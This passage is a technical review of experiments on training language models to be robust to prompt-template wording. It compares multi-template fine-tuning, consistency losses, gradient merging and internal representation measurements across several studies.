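Sadrieh's July 2026 thesis reports a very similar experiment on the same four models. In its main comparison, every method was trained only on label-consistent templates, and three of the test datasets had one fewer template. The rankings differ between the two works when scores are averaged over the four models.

| Training | Paper: average | Paper: worst template | Thesis: average | Thesis: worst template |
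|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template (the first, in the thesis) | 0.567 | 0.363 | 0.556 | 0.397 |
| All shuffled | 0.599 | 0.415 | 0.581 | 0.427 |
| One at a time | 0.599 | 0.442 | 0.577 | 0.432 |
| All in one batch | 0.596 | 0.441 | 0.563 | 0.406 |
| PPCL | 0.590 | 0.409 | 0.564 | 0.422 |
| CoIN | 0.589 | 0.426 | 0.573 | 0.434 |

In both works, every multi-template method beats single-template training on these averages, but the multi-template methods rank differently. On the worst-template score, "all in one batch" is nearly the best method in the paper but the lowest of the five in the thesis, where CoIN is the highest by a fifth of a point. The thesis recommends plain shuffling, while the paper recommends either plain shuffling or one template at a time.

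Some exceptions are also inconsistent between the paper and the thesis. In the thesis, CoIN's average on Qwen3-8B is slightly below that of plain shuffling, and multi-template training does not reduce the worst-template score on Llama3.1-8B. PPCL's success on Llama3.1-8B is more consistent, because there it has both the highest worst-template Rouge-L score in the thesis (0.563) and the best rank accuracy. The paper reports a score of 0.470 for the same combination. PPCL's success depends on the model, however, since it falls below the first single-template baseline on both Qwen models in the thesis.

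The rank-accuracy figures in the paper and the thesis are identical to four decimal places, although the Rouge-L figures differ. The paper's rank-accuracy results therefore probably come from the same models as the thesis's, and do not independently confirm the thesis's findings.

The significance tests in both works resample the test examples, so they measure how much a score depends on the choice of test examples, but not how much it would change if the model were retrained with the same method. Differences of one or two points between multi-template methods are therefore weak evidence that either method is better.

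### The gap that remains

Sadrieh and Štefánik report that the gap between the best and worst templates remains at 40–57% of the average score across the methods. With scores averaged over the four models, the gap is about 56% for the single-template baseline and 40–47% for the multi-template methods. It varies greatly between models. On Llama3.2-1B, training with one template at a time reduced it from 87% to 51%. On Llama3.1-8B, it was 33% with a single template and 30% with CoIN.

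These percentages overstate sensitivity to equivalent prompts, because some test templates have different expected answers, such as "yes" instead of "true". Sadrieh also scored his models on label-consistent test templates alone. For plain shuffling, the gap falls from 44% of the average score to 18%. The other multi-template methods have gaps of 16 to 21% on these templates, compared with 23 to 29% for the three single-template baselines. Part of the fall occurs because a smaller set of templates tends to have a smaller spread of scores. But prompts with different expected answers are not strictly variants of each other, so the lower figures are a better estimate of the sensitivity that remains after training.

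Choosing a better template would not close the whole gap. On average, a fixed ranking of templates leaves 54% of the best-to-worst gap for single examples unexplained. The unexplained share is above 70% for ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and for WiC, a test of word senses. It is only 15% for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task in which a few templates work badly for almost every example.

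A high share can also mean that a model is guessing. Suppose a model picks randomly between two answers under each of ten templates. Almost every example will have at least one right and one wrong answer, so the average gap for single examples is close to 1. Each template scores about 50%, so the gap for the whole dataset is close to zero and the share is close to 100%. This may be why the share is highest for Qwen3-0.6B, at 66%, and lowest for Qwen3-8B, at 41%.

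### The number and choice of templates

Both works show that several templates are better than one. Sadrieh tested whether the number or the choice of templates matters more by training the two small models on the first one, two or three templates of each dataset, on all the label-consistent templates, and on all available templates. The first two columns of scores give the average and worst-template results on new tasks with new templates. The last two columns give the average on new examples from the training tasks, under the label-consistent training templates.

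| Templates per dataset | Llama3.2-1B, new tasks | Qwen3-0.6B, new tasks | Llama3.2-1B, familiar tasks | Qwen3-0.6B, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 / 0.274 | 0.521 / 0.379 | 0.581 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.527 / 0.326 | 0.532 / 0.379 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| 3 | 0.491 / 0.269 | 0.538 / 0.392 | 0.678 | 0.677 |
| 5.3 on average | 0.522 / 0.309 | 0.548 / 0.441 | 0.705 | 0.698 |
| 6.3 on average | 0.541 / 0.375 | 0.549 / 0.452 | 0.699 | 0.702 |

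On familiar tasks, adding the second template produced the largest gain, and later ones helped less. On new tasks, Qwen3-0.6B improved steadily, but adding the third template lowered Llama3.2-1B's score by almost four points. Sadrieh thinks this template suited the model poorly, since it also gave the lowest score of the first three when each was used alone.

The gains on familiar tasks were about three times as large as those on new ones. Going from one template to 5.3 raised the average on familiar tasks by 12 points for Llama3.2-1B and 8 for Qwen3-0.6B, but on new tasks by only 4 and 3. This fits the earlier warning that accuracy on the training templates overstates accuracy on new ones, but doesn't prove it, because the tasks changed along with the templates.

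Each extra template also added training steps, and the last row includes the ten datasets that lack enough label-consistent templates. The 16,000-prompt test proposed earlier would remove both differences. Sadrieh's results fit the prediction that variety helps, but they can't show whether variety matters more than the number of examples.

Choosing a single good template proved unreliable. Sadrieh used the results of a multi-template model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring template for each dataset. Qwen3-0.6B did slightly better on new tasks after training on the lowest-scoring templates (0.541) than on the highest-scoring ones (0.532). On Llama3.2-1B, both sets did worse than randomly chosen templates. The best template was the same for both models on only about 30% of datasets. No single-template run matched plain shuffling of all templates, so a developer who can use several templates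 has little reason to search for the best one.

### Merging gradients instead of averaging them

Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, which choose the direction of each update by a vote across templates, were the only methods in these experiments that clearly made answers to individual examples more stable. Sadrieh's main measure of stability is the variance across templates for "solvable" examples, as defined earlier. On Llama3.2-1B, this variance was 0.067 with Prompt-TIES and 0.063 with Prompt-DARE, compared with 0.119 for ordinary training with all templates in one batch. On Qwen3-0.6B, it was 0.056 with either method and 0.111 without them.

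The drop in average score depends on the baseline. Compared with training on the same batches without merging, Prompt-TIES lost less than a point on both models, while Prompt-DARE lost 2.3 points on Llama3.2-1B. Compared with training on one template at a time, the best schedule for Llama3.2-1B, the two methods lost 4 and 6 points. Neither method had the highest worst-template score on either model. This is possible because changes to individual answers can cancel out in a template's average.

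Variance can fall because a model becomes consistently wrong. Sadrieh tested six questions under seven templates each, choosing questions that the model trained with plain shuffling had answered especially inconsistently. Prompt-TIES raised the number of correct answers from 20 to 29 out of 42, and its answers to four of the six questions were the same under every template. One of those four answers was wrong, although the plain-shuffling model had answered that question correctly under three templates. The variance measure covers only "solvable" questions, which excludes any that a model always gets wrong, so this worse result lowers the variance. The sample also favors Prompt-TIES, because almost any other model would look more consistent on questions chosen for the plain-shuffling model's inconsistency.

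The advantage disappeared on the two 8B models. Prompt-TIES had a variance of 0.026 on Llama3.1-8B, compared with 0.022 for PPCL. Its variance on Qwen3-8B was 0.034, no better than ordinary training with the same batches. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, because the corrections it learns for different templates may not share a coordinate system. Voting on each weight would then compare quantities that don't correspond.

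The experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size, because both 8B models used LoRA and neither small model did. The 8B models also had a variance of only 0.02 to 0.04 under every method, which left less variance to reduce. Training a 1B model with LoRA, or an 8B model without it, would separate the two effects.

Sadrieh did not tune the learning rates for his two methods, so better settings might improve their scores. He also notes that in large studies of multi-task training, ordinary training matched special ways of combining gradients once it was well tuned, which resembles the DomainBed result. In his experiments, however, the reduction in variance on the small models was much larger than the differences between the ordinary schedules.

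### Studies that report larger gains

Other studies report bigger improvements from training for consistency, but most compare the trained model with a weaker baseline or use an easier test. The table shows the designs of four studies.

| Study | Baseline | Templates or wording at test | Tasks at test | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadrieh and Štefánik | Single-template and multi-template fine-tuning | New | New | Learning rate for every loss; weight of PPCL but not CoIN |
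| Sadrieh | Single-template and multi-template fine-tuning | New | New | As above, with no learning-rate search for Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE |
| *Flip-Flop Consistency* | Untrained model and an earlier consistency method | Familiar in the main test, new on four datasets | Familiar in the main test, new in 80 transfers | Limited search; labeled validation data decide between models |
| *RoParQ* | Untuned model with a different prompt | New questions, reworded by the same two models | Familiar | One reported setting; validation loss decides between checkpoints |

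*Flip-Flop Consistency* has the most informative design of the positive studies because it separates two parts of its method. The first takes a vote among the model's answers to different prompt variants of each question. If more than half agree, that answer becomes the label for every variant, and the model trains on it with ordinary cross-entropy. The second part is a loss for variants where the model was less confident or disagreed with the majority. It pulls the model's output distributions on those variants towards its distributions on the variants where it chose the majority answer most confidently.

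The study tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the 11 datasets that Sadrieh and Štefánik use for testing. Agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen variants of a question get the same prediction, and F1 measures accuracy by combining precision and recall. The table gives the average change from the untrained model, in percentage points. "Swarm distillation" is the earlier consistency method, which trains the model to produce matching output distributions across prompt variants, without labels.

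| Training | Agreement | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Majority label only | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Majority label and second loss | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the majority label. The second loss raised F1 by 0.6 points and left agreement unchanged. Training on a shared label under several templates is multi-template fine-tuning that uses the model's own answers instead of correct ones. The largest gains in the study are therefore better evidence for varied data than for a consistency loss. Sadrieh and Štefánik also found more support for varied data.

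The gains depended on how reliable the majority answers were. F1 on HellaSwag rose from 35.4 to 70.3. On WiC, where the majority answers were least reliable, F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0 while agreement rose from 85 to 87%. On a test of pronoun reference, F1 also fell slightly while agreement rose slightly. These are small examples of the danger noted earlier, that training towards the majority can make errors more consistent. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained with the full method gained about 8 points of F1 and 14 of agreement on average, so the result isn't limited to one family of models.

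The study also tested transfer by training the model on one dataset and testing it on another. The trained model had a higher F1 than the untrained model on 74 of 80 pairs of training and test datasets, and higher agreement on 64. The average gains were 7.6 points in F1 and 7.5 points in agreement. The training datasets did not include the three on which the method had worked badly. The transfer test also had no model fine-tuned on correct labels for comparison, so the gains could also come from general practice in this kind of question.

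In a further test on four datasets, training on 5 or 10 templates generally improved performance on 5 other templates, though increasing the number from 5 to 10 slightly reduced F1 on the ANLI R3 dataset. The overall result agrees with Sadrieh's template-count experiment, but the gain on new templates is easier to interpret here because the task stayed the same.

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to check their own answers against a paraphrase. Each training example contains a multiple-choice question, a reworded version, and an instruction to restate the question, confirm that the answer stays the same, and then answer. The benchmark contains each original question and two paraphrases by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its consistency score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation in accuracy across the three versions. The table shows the standard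 deviations before and after fine-tuning, converted back from these scores, and lower values are better.

| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: deviation | Math: accuracy | Math: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 0.220 → 0.162 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 0.264 → 0.201 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 0.158 → 0.138 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 0.151 → 0.163 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 0.139 → 0.132 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 0.045 → 0.035 |

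Consistency improved in five of the six cases, but on math Llama-3.1-8B became less accurate and Mistral-7B became less consistent. On general knowledge, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B still had a higher deviation (0.162) than the untuned 70B model in the same family (0.107), although Choi describes the tuned models as comparable to much larger ones.

The design can't show that training on paraphrases caused the gains, because it didn't include a model with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. Also, only the tuned models were prompted at test time to paraphrase the question first, so part of the improvement might come from that instruction.

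Llama-3.1-8B showed the largest gain. Its deviation on general knowledge fell by 0.058, compared with 0.020 for Mistral-7B and 0.007 for Qwen3-4B. The choice of questions probably inflates this gain as well, because the benchmark kept only questions that Llama reliably answered correctly in one or two of their three versions. Almost any change to Llama would make it look more consistent on these questions, as with the six questions in Sadrieh's sample.

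The original CoIN study had a stronger baseline. *Flip-Flop Consistency* reports that CoIN, which trained on paraphrased instructions, was 2.5% more accurate on average than continued instruction tuning. Unlike the training paraphrases, the test prompts contained typos, substituted words, random sequences and paraphrases in other languages. This is evidence for CoIN, but under different conditions from those of Sadrieh and Štefánik. Continued tuning starts from a model that already follows instructions, and most of these prompt changes do not alter the structure of the request.

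According to the same summary, PPCL recovers much of the performance that a model loses on perturbed requests. Qiang and colleagues kept the instruction around the request fixed, so a loss that works for their problem may not work for new templates on new tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik mention one earlier comparison, by Seleznyov and colleagues (2025), that included both PPCL and multi-template training, but it tested small changes such as different separators.

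PAFT, a method by Wei and colleagues (2025), relies on varied data instead of a special loss. A commercial language model writes the prompt paraphrases, and training switches from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. Sadrieh notes that Wei and colleagues did not test other schedules. He imitated their schedule by training on one paraphrase at a time and found no consistent advantage over shuffling the paraphrases.

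Two of the methods described earlier provide little evidence about robustness to unfamiliar wording. Peyrard and colleagues tested their turn-taking scheme on a format from its training data, and Cheng and colleagues designed their gradient mask for transfer between subjects.

### Limits of the comparisons

Most of the trained models in this section have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models might respond differently to the same losses, and CoIN's slightly better results on the 8B models make this worth testing. However, Sadrieh trained the output layer of Llama3.1-8B but not that of Qwen3-8B, and he advises caution about all the Qwen3-8B results.

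The test tasks have short answers, usually one of a few fixed options. Prompt sensitivity may be different in essays or long chains of reasoning, where two answers can differ in many ways and still both be good. The templates also don't include typos, which caused some of the largest accuracy losses for current models in *Brittlebench*. All the training was supervised fine-tuning, so the experiments don't show how later reinforcement learning would affect the gains.

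PPCL and CoIN each represent a family of methods, so Sadrieh and Štefánik limit their conclusions to these two versions. They also acknowledge that a full search of the loss weights might narrow the differences. Such a search seems unlikely to change PPCL's results much. On Qwen3-0.6B, weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 gave averages of 0.509, 0.509 and 0.495, and the average dropped sharply, to 0.353, only at a weight of 100. As the weight increased from 0.1 to 10, the worst-template score rose slightly, from 0.349 to 0.367.

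The results for CoIN are less conclusive because nobody tuned its weight or temperature for these models. Its published weight of 1,000 came from a different starting model and different data. A fair follow-up test would tune both settings on validation templates absent from training and give plain shuffling the same number of trials.

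## Measurements of what invariance losses change inside a model

PPCL and CoIN rarely beat ordinary training on several templates. Either the losses did not reach their targets, or they reached them without making the model's answers better or more stable. Measurements inside the trained models help distinguish these explanations.

### Attributes that survive adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used domain-adversarial training on text classifiers, with an adversary that tried to predict the writer's demographic attributes from the classifier's features. Although the adversary ended up at chance level, a new classifier trained afterwards on the same features could still recover the attributes.

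One possible cause is an adversary that is too weak. Another is that the features keep changing while the adversary trains. Suppose a feature is +1 under template 1 and −1 under template 2, and the adversary, a domain classifier, has learned that positive values mean template 1. The reversed gradient pushes the two values towards each other, but it can push them past zero, so that their signs swap. The adversary is then wrong on every prompt, and by the time it has learned the new rule, the signs may have swapped again. Its average accuracy over training is close to chance, yet a new classifier trained on the final features would be right every time.

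For prompts, this result means that a developer who trained a model against a template classifier would need to test the model with a new classifier, at several layers and tokens. Even if the new classifier could recover the template, that would not prove that the model is sensitive to it, since the model may use that information only to choose the form of its reply.

### Contrastive training and the readout position

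CoIN's loss acts on the model's internal state at the last token of the answer. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured its effect there and at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. For each review, they averaged the cosine similarity between its final-layer vectors under different templates, then subtracted the average similarity between its vectors and those of other reviews. This difference, called "separation" below, is zero if a review's vectors are, on average, as similar to those of other reviews as they are to each other.

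The table gives the separation on new tasks with new templates. "Best other" is the highest value among PPCL and the ordinary training schedules.

| Model | End of answer: CoIN | End of answer: best other | End of prompt: CoIN | End of prompt: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.779 | 0.016 | 0.210 | 0.260 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.790 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.757 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.063 |
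| Qwen3-8B | 0.736 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.022 |

At the end of the answer, where training applies the loss, CoIN reached its target, and the separation was almost as large on new tasks as on familiar ones (0.74–0.81). But the invariance is spurious, because a few tokens earlier, at the end of the prompt, CoIN's lead shrank to 0.03 or less on the Qwen models and disappeared on the Llama models.

Even the success at the end of the answer may mean little, because a vector that encodes only the answer could produce it. In a task with two equally common answers, two examples with the same answer would have a similarity of 1. If examples with different answers have a similarity of −0.56, the average similarity to other examples is 0.22 and the separation is 0.78, about what CoIN achieved. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the weak results at the end of the prompt, where the model doesn't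 have the answer yet.

Ordinary training on several templates also increased the separation at the end of the prompt, although no loss term explicitly encouraged it. On Llama3.2-1B, the separation was 0.086 after training on a single template and 0.260 after training on several templates, one at a time.

Qwen3-8B is a partial exception. CoIN's lead of 0.03 is small in absolute terms, but its separation is more than twice that of any other method in the table. A small difference may still matter, because cosine similarities can all lie close together when the vectors share a large common component. In the tables in Sadrieh's thesis, CoIN also had the lowest variance per example on this model across label-consistent templates, at 0.014, compared with 0.020 for the next-best method. However, this is only one model, and Sadrieh advises treating its results with caution.

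The thesis and the paper report identical internal measurements, so these measurements, like the rank-accuracy figures, probably come from one set of models. The task scores compared with these measurements below come from the thesis.

### Output divergence on familiar and new tasks

PPCL trains a model to reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its outputs for different variants of a prompt. The best baseline is ordinary training with all templates in one batch, because PPCL uses the same batches and only adds the divergence term. The table gives the divergence for the first token of the answer, and lower values mean more consistent outputs. "Familiar" means new examples of the training tasks under the training templates, and "new" means new tasks under new templates.

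| Model | Familiar: single template | Familiar: all in one batch | Familiar: PPCL | New: single template | New: all in one batch | New: PPCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.070 | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.114 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.085 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.126 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.080 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.145 | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.069 |

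On familiar tasks, PPCL had the lowest divergence of any method on both Llama models. But the extra loss contributed little, since most of the drop in divergence from the single-template level also occurred without it. On new tasks, PPCL no longer had an advantage over the baseline on either Llama model. It had the highest divergence of the multi-template methods on Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B.

Different learning rates complicate three of these comparisons. On Qwen3-0.6B, for example, PPCL's learning rate was a third of the baseline's, which might explain why PPCL failed to reach its target even on familiar tasks. The two methods used the same rate only on Qwen3-8B, where PPCL reduced the divergence by 11% on familiar tasks and by about 1% on new ones. This is the cleanest evidence that the loss's effect does not transfer to new tasks, although it comes from one model.

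The new tasks also came with new templates, so the measurements can't show whether PPCL's effect fails on unfamiliar wording, unfamiliar tasks or only the combination. Testing the training tasks with new templates would separate these possibilities. Comparing a method's scores on familiar and new tasks is also risky because the tasks have different kinds of answers, so it is safer to compare different methods on the same tasks.

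Low divergence is not a sufficient goal. On Llama3.2-1B, the single-template model had lower divergence on new tasks than any multi-template model, but its average Rouge-L under the same templates was 0.455, compared with 0.534 for plain shuffling.

Sadrieh also tested whether methods with lower divergence gave more stable answers. For each model, he calculated the rank correlation between divergence and variance per example across the seven multi-template methods, then averaged the correlations over the four models. The average was 0.71 on familiar tasks, so methods with lower divergence tended to have lower variance. On new tasks it was only 0.13, so divergence on the training templates is of little use for choosing a method that will give stable answers on new tasks.

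### Moving the contrastive loss to the end of the prompt

The separation at the end of the prompt looked like a better target than the separation at the end of the answer. On new tasks, its average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.38, compared with 0.08. Based on the scores in the thesis, the correlation was positive for all four models, ranging from 0.29 to 0.50.

This evidence is weak because it covers only seven methods. If there were no relationship, the correlation for one model would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.41. For an average over four independent models, the standard deviation would be about 0.20, so the observed average of 0.38 is slightly less than two standard deviations from zero. The four models are not fully independent, because they were trained with the same methods on the same data.

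To test the relationship directly, Sadrieh then retrained the two small models with CoIN's loss at the last token of the prompt and kept everything else the same. The separation at that position rose from 0.21 to 0.61 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 on Qwen3-0.6B. At the end of the answer, the separation fell almost to zero, so each version of the loss produced separation only at the position where it was applied.

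Average Rouge-L fell by 0.4 points on Llama3.2-1B and 4.4 points on Qwen3-0.6B, and both models still scored lower than with plain shuffling. Sadrieh describes the variance per example as unchanged or slightly worse.

This is evidence against the idea that greater separation makes a model more accurate. If it did, increasing separation directly should have raised accuracy too, whatever the method. The correlation could instead come from a common cause. For example, some ways of training on varied templates may teach a model to extract the relevant content of a review, which would improve its answers and also bring the variants of the review closer together.

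The contrastive loss can produce the same separation in other ways. Suppose review A is about the film *Harbour* and review B is about *Winter*. A model can bring the variants of review A together and push review B away by encoding the film's title. Because the title contains no information about sentiment, the separation would be high without the model being any better at distinguishing praise from complaint.

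The change of 0.4 points on Llama3.2-1B could easily be due to chance differences between training runs, so the evidence of harm comes from one model. Sadrieh did not test the relocated loss on the two 8B models, where CoIN compared better with ordinary training. He also kept the original version's settings, including its weight of 1,000. The loss raised the separation to more than twice the highest value any other method reached on either model, and it may have damaged other parts of the representation. A weaker loss could have a different effect. The result shows that high separation at the end of the prompt is not enough for good answers, but it doesn't show that separation is irrelevant.

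A more direct test would change the internal state without retraining the model. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, did this for prompts that ask for different things, such as the topic of a story and the emotion it expresses. They ran the model under one prompt, replaced one layer's state at the last prompt token with an estimate of the state the other prompt would have produced, and let the model continue. They obtained the estimate by applying a transformation to the original state, using the same transformation for every story.

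Even a constant shift made the model's answers more like those under the other prompt. A general linear transformation with a shift came close to reproducing the other prompt's arrangement of the stories in the representation, and the answers improved accordingly. The state at the end of the prompt therefore affects the answer, at least when the prompts are for different tasks.

A developer could adapt this method to prompt variants, although this is an inference. Suppose a model classifies a review correctly under template 1 and incorrectly under template 2. The developer would run template 2, insert the state from template 1 at the last prompt token, and check whether this corrects the answer. If it does, the difference at that position was enough to cause the error. If it doesn't, later layers may be picking up the wording from earlier tokens, and aligning the last token's state would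 not fix the problem.

Another result in the thesis suggests that neither internal measure captures what makes answers stable. On Llama3.2-1B, compared with ordinary training on the same batches, merging the gradients with Prompt-TIES reduced the variance per example across label-consistent templates from 0.080 to 0.032. It barely changed the separation at the end of the prompt (0.185 and 0.181) or the output divergence (0.081 and 0.083). On Qwen3-0.6B, the variance fell by about half, again with little change in either measure.

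The size of that improvement depends on which examples count as "solvable". Sadrieh's main threshold is a Rouge-L score of 0.375, which a partly correct answer can reach. At that threshold, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance across all the test templates by 44% on Llama3.2-1B and 50% on Qwen3-0.6B. If only examples with at least one perfect score count, the reductions are 25% and 35%.

### Conflict between the templates' gradients

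Comparing the gradients from different templates shows how similar their updates would be. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured this on the two Llama models while training with all templates in one batch. Every 1,000 steps, they computed a separate gradient for each template on held-out examples from the training tasks. The table gives the averages over training.

| Measure | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B |
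|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity between two templates' gradients | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Cosine similarity of the most conflicting pair | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Weights for which at least two gradients have opposite signs | 57% | 64% |
| Length lost by averaging the gradients | 19.7% | 17.5% |
| Effective number of different directions | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The figures for the 8B model cover only the weights that LoRA adds, so its higher sign conflict does not show that sign conflict increases with model size.

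Gradients from different templates can have a positive cosine similarity even when some of them disagree in sign on most weights. Suppose that a weight's gradient under each of five templates is the sum of a shared part and a template-specific part, all drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The correlation between any two templates is then 0.5, but all five gradients have the same sign on only one-third of the weights, so the other two-thirds show a conflict. Five gradients of equal length with a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.54 lose about 20% of their length when averaged.

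The sign conflict and the lost length therefore add little to what the cosine similarity already shows. This calculation is an inference, and real gradients are not exactly normal, but it suggests that we should expect sign conflicts on 57–64% of weights when gradients broadly agree and also vary by template.

It is also unclear how much of this variation comes from wording. Gradients from two different sets of reviews would differ even under the same template, and averaging over a batch is the usual way to reduce such differences. Measuring the similarity between these gradients would provide a baseline, but neither the paper nor the thesis includes one.

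On Llama3.2-1B, the share of weights whose gradients had opposite signs fell only slightly, from 61.5% to 56.1%, over about 6,000 training steps. By the end, the model's outputs on familiar tasks were about four times as consistent, measured by divergence, as those of a model trained on a single template. Gradient conflict is therefore a poor indicator of how much a model's answers depend on wording.

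The conflict was strongest in the early layers. In the attention weights of Llama3.1-8B, the share with opposite signs fell from 81% in the first layer to 57% in the last, while the cosine similarity rose from 0.35 to 0.60. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that early layers depend more on the surface form of the prompt, and that the conflict fades as later layers represent its meaning. This is plausible, but gradients also pass through more of the network to reach the early layers, which could make them less similar for reasons unrelated to wording. The missing baseline would also help to test this.

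Cheng and colleagues offer one of the two main interpretations of gradient conflict. They treat it as a sign that a weight carries shortcuts, and reduce the updates to such weights. Their evidence comes from problems with the same logic in different subjects. On one reasoning benchmark, their method reached 79.4% accuracy on unfamiliar data, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.2% for the best alternative. Internal representations also varied less across versions of a problem, with a spread of 0.031 instead of 0.142. These results make the interpretation credible for changes of subject, but the experiments didn't include changes of template.

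Sadrieh and Štefánik instead regard the conflict as interference between the templates' updates, which training on one template per batch keeps apart. However, they also recommend plain shuffling, which mixes templates within a batch. With separate batches, the conflicting gradients still cancel, but over several steps. Suppose the gradients of one weight under four templates are 0.6, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.1. Four small updates, one per template, add up to 0.8 times the learning rate, the same total as four updates with the mean gradient of 0.2. The equality is only approximate because each update slightly changes the later gradients. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, also averages recent gradients, which brings the two schedules closer together. The schedules' task scores were also close, and their order differed between the two works, so there is little evidence that scheduling around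 the conflict helps.

Gradient merging provides better evidence that the conflict matters, because it changes how training resolves it. Merging made answers more stable on both small models but gave no clear advantage on Llama3.1-8B. The measured conflict there was about the same as on Llama3.2-1B, so the amount of conflict does not predict whether merging will help. Sadrieh attributes the difference to LoRA.

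An experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this explanation. When they applied their mask to the two LoRA matrices instead of the reconstructed full matrix, accuracy fell by 4.7 points. Their mask and the sign vote are different operations, but both compare gradients one weight at a time. Reconstructing the full matrix before the vote would therefore test whether Prompt-TIES can also work with LoRA.
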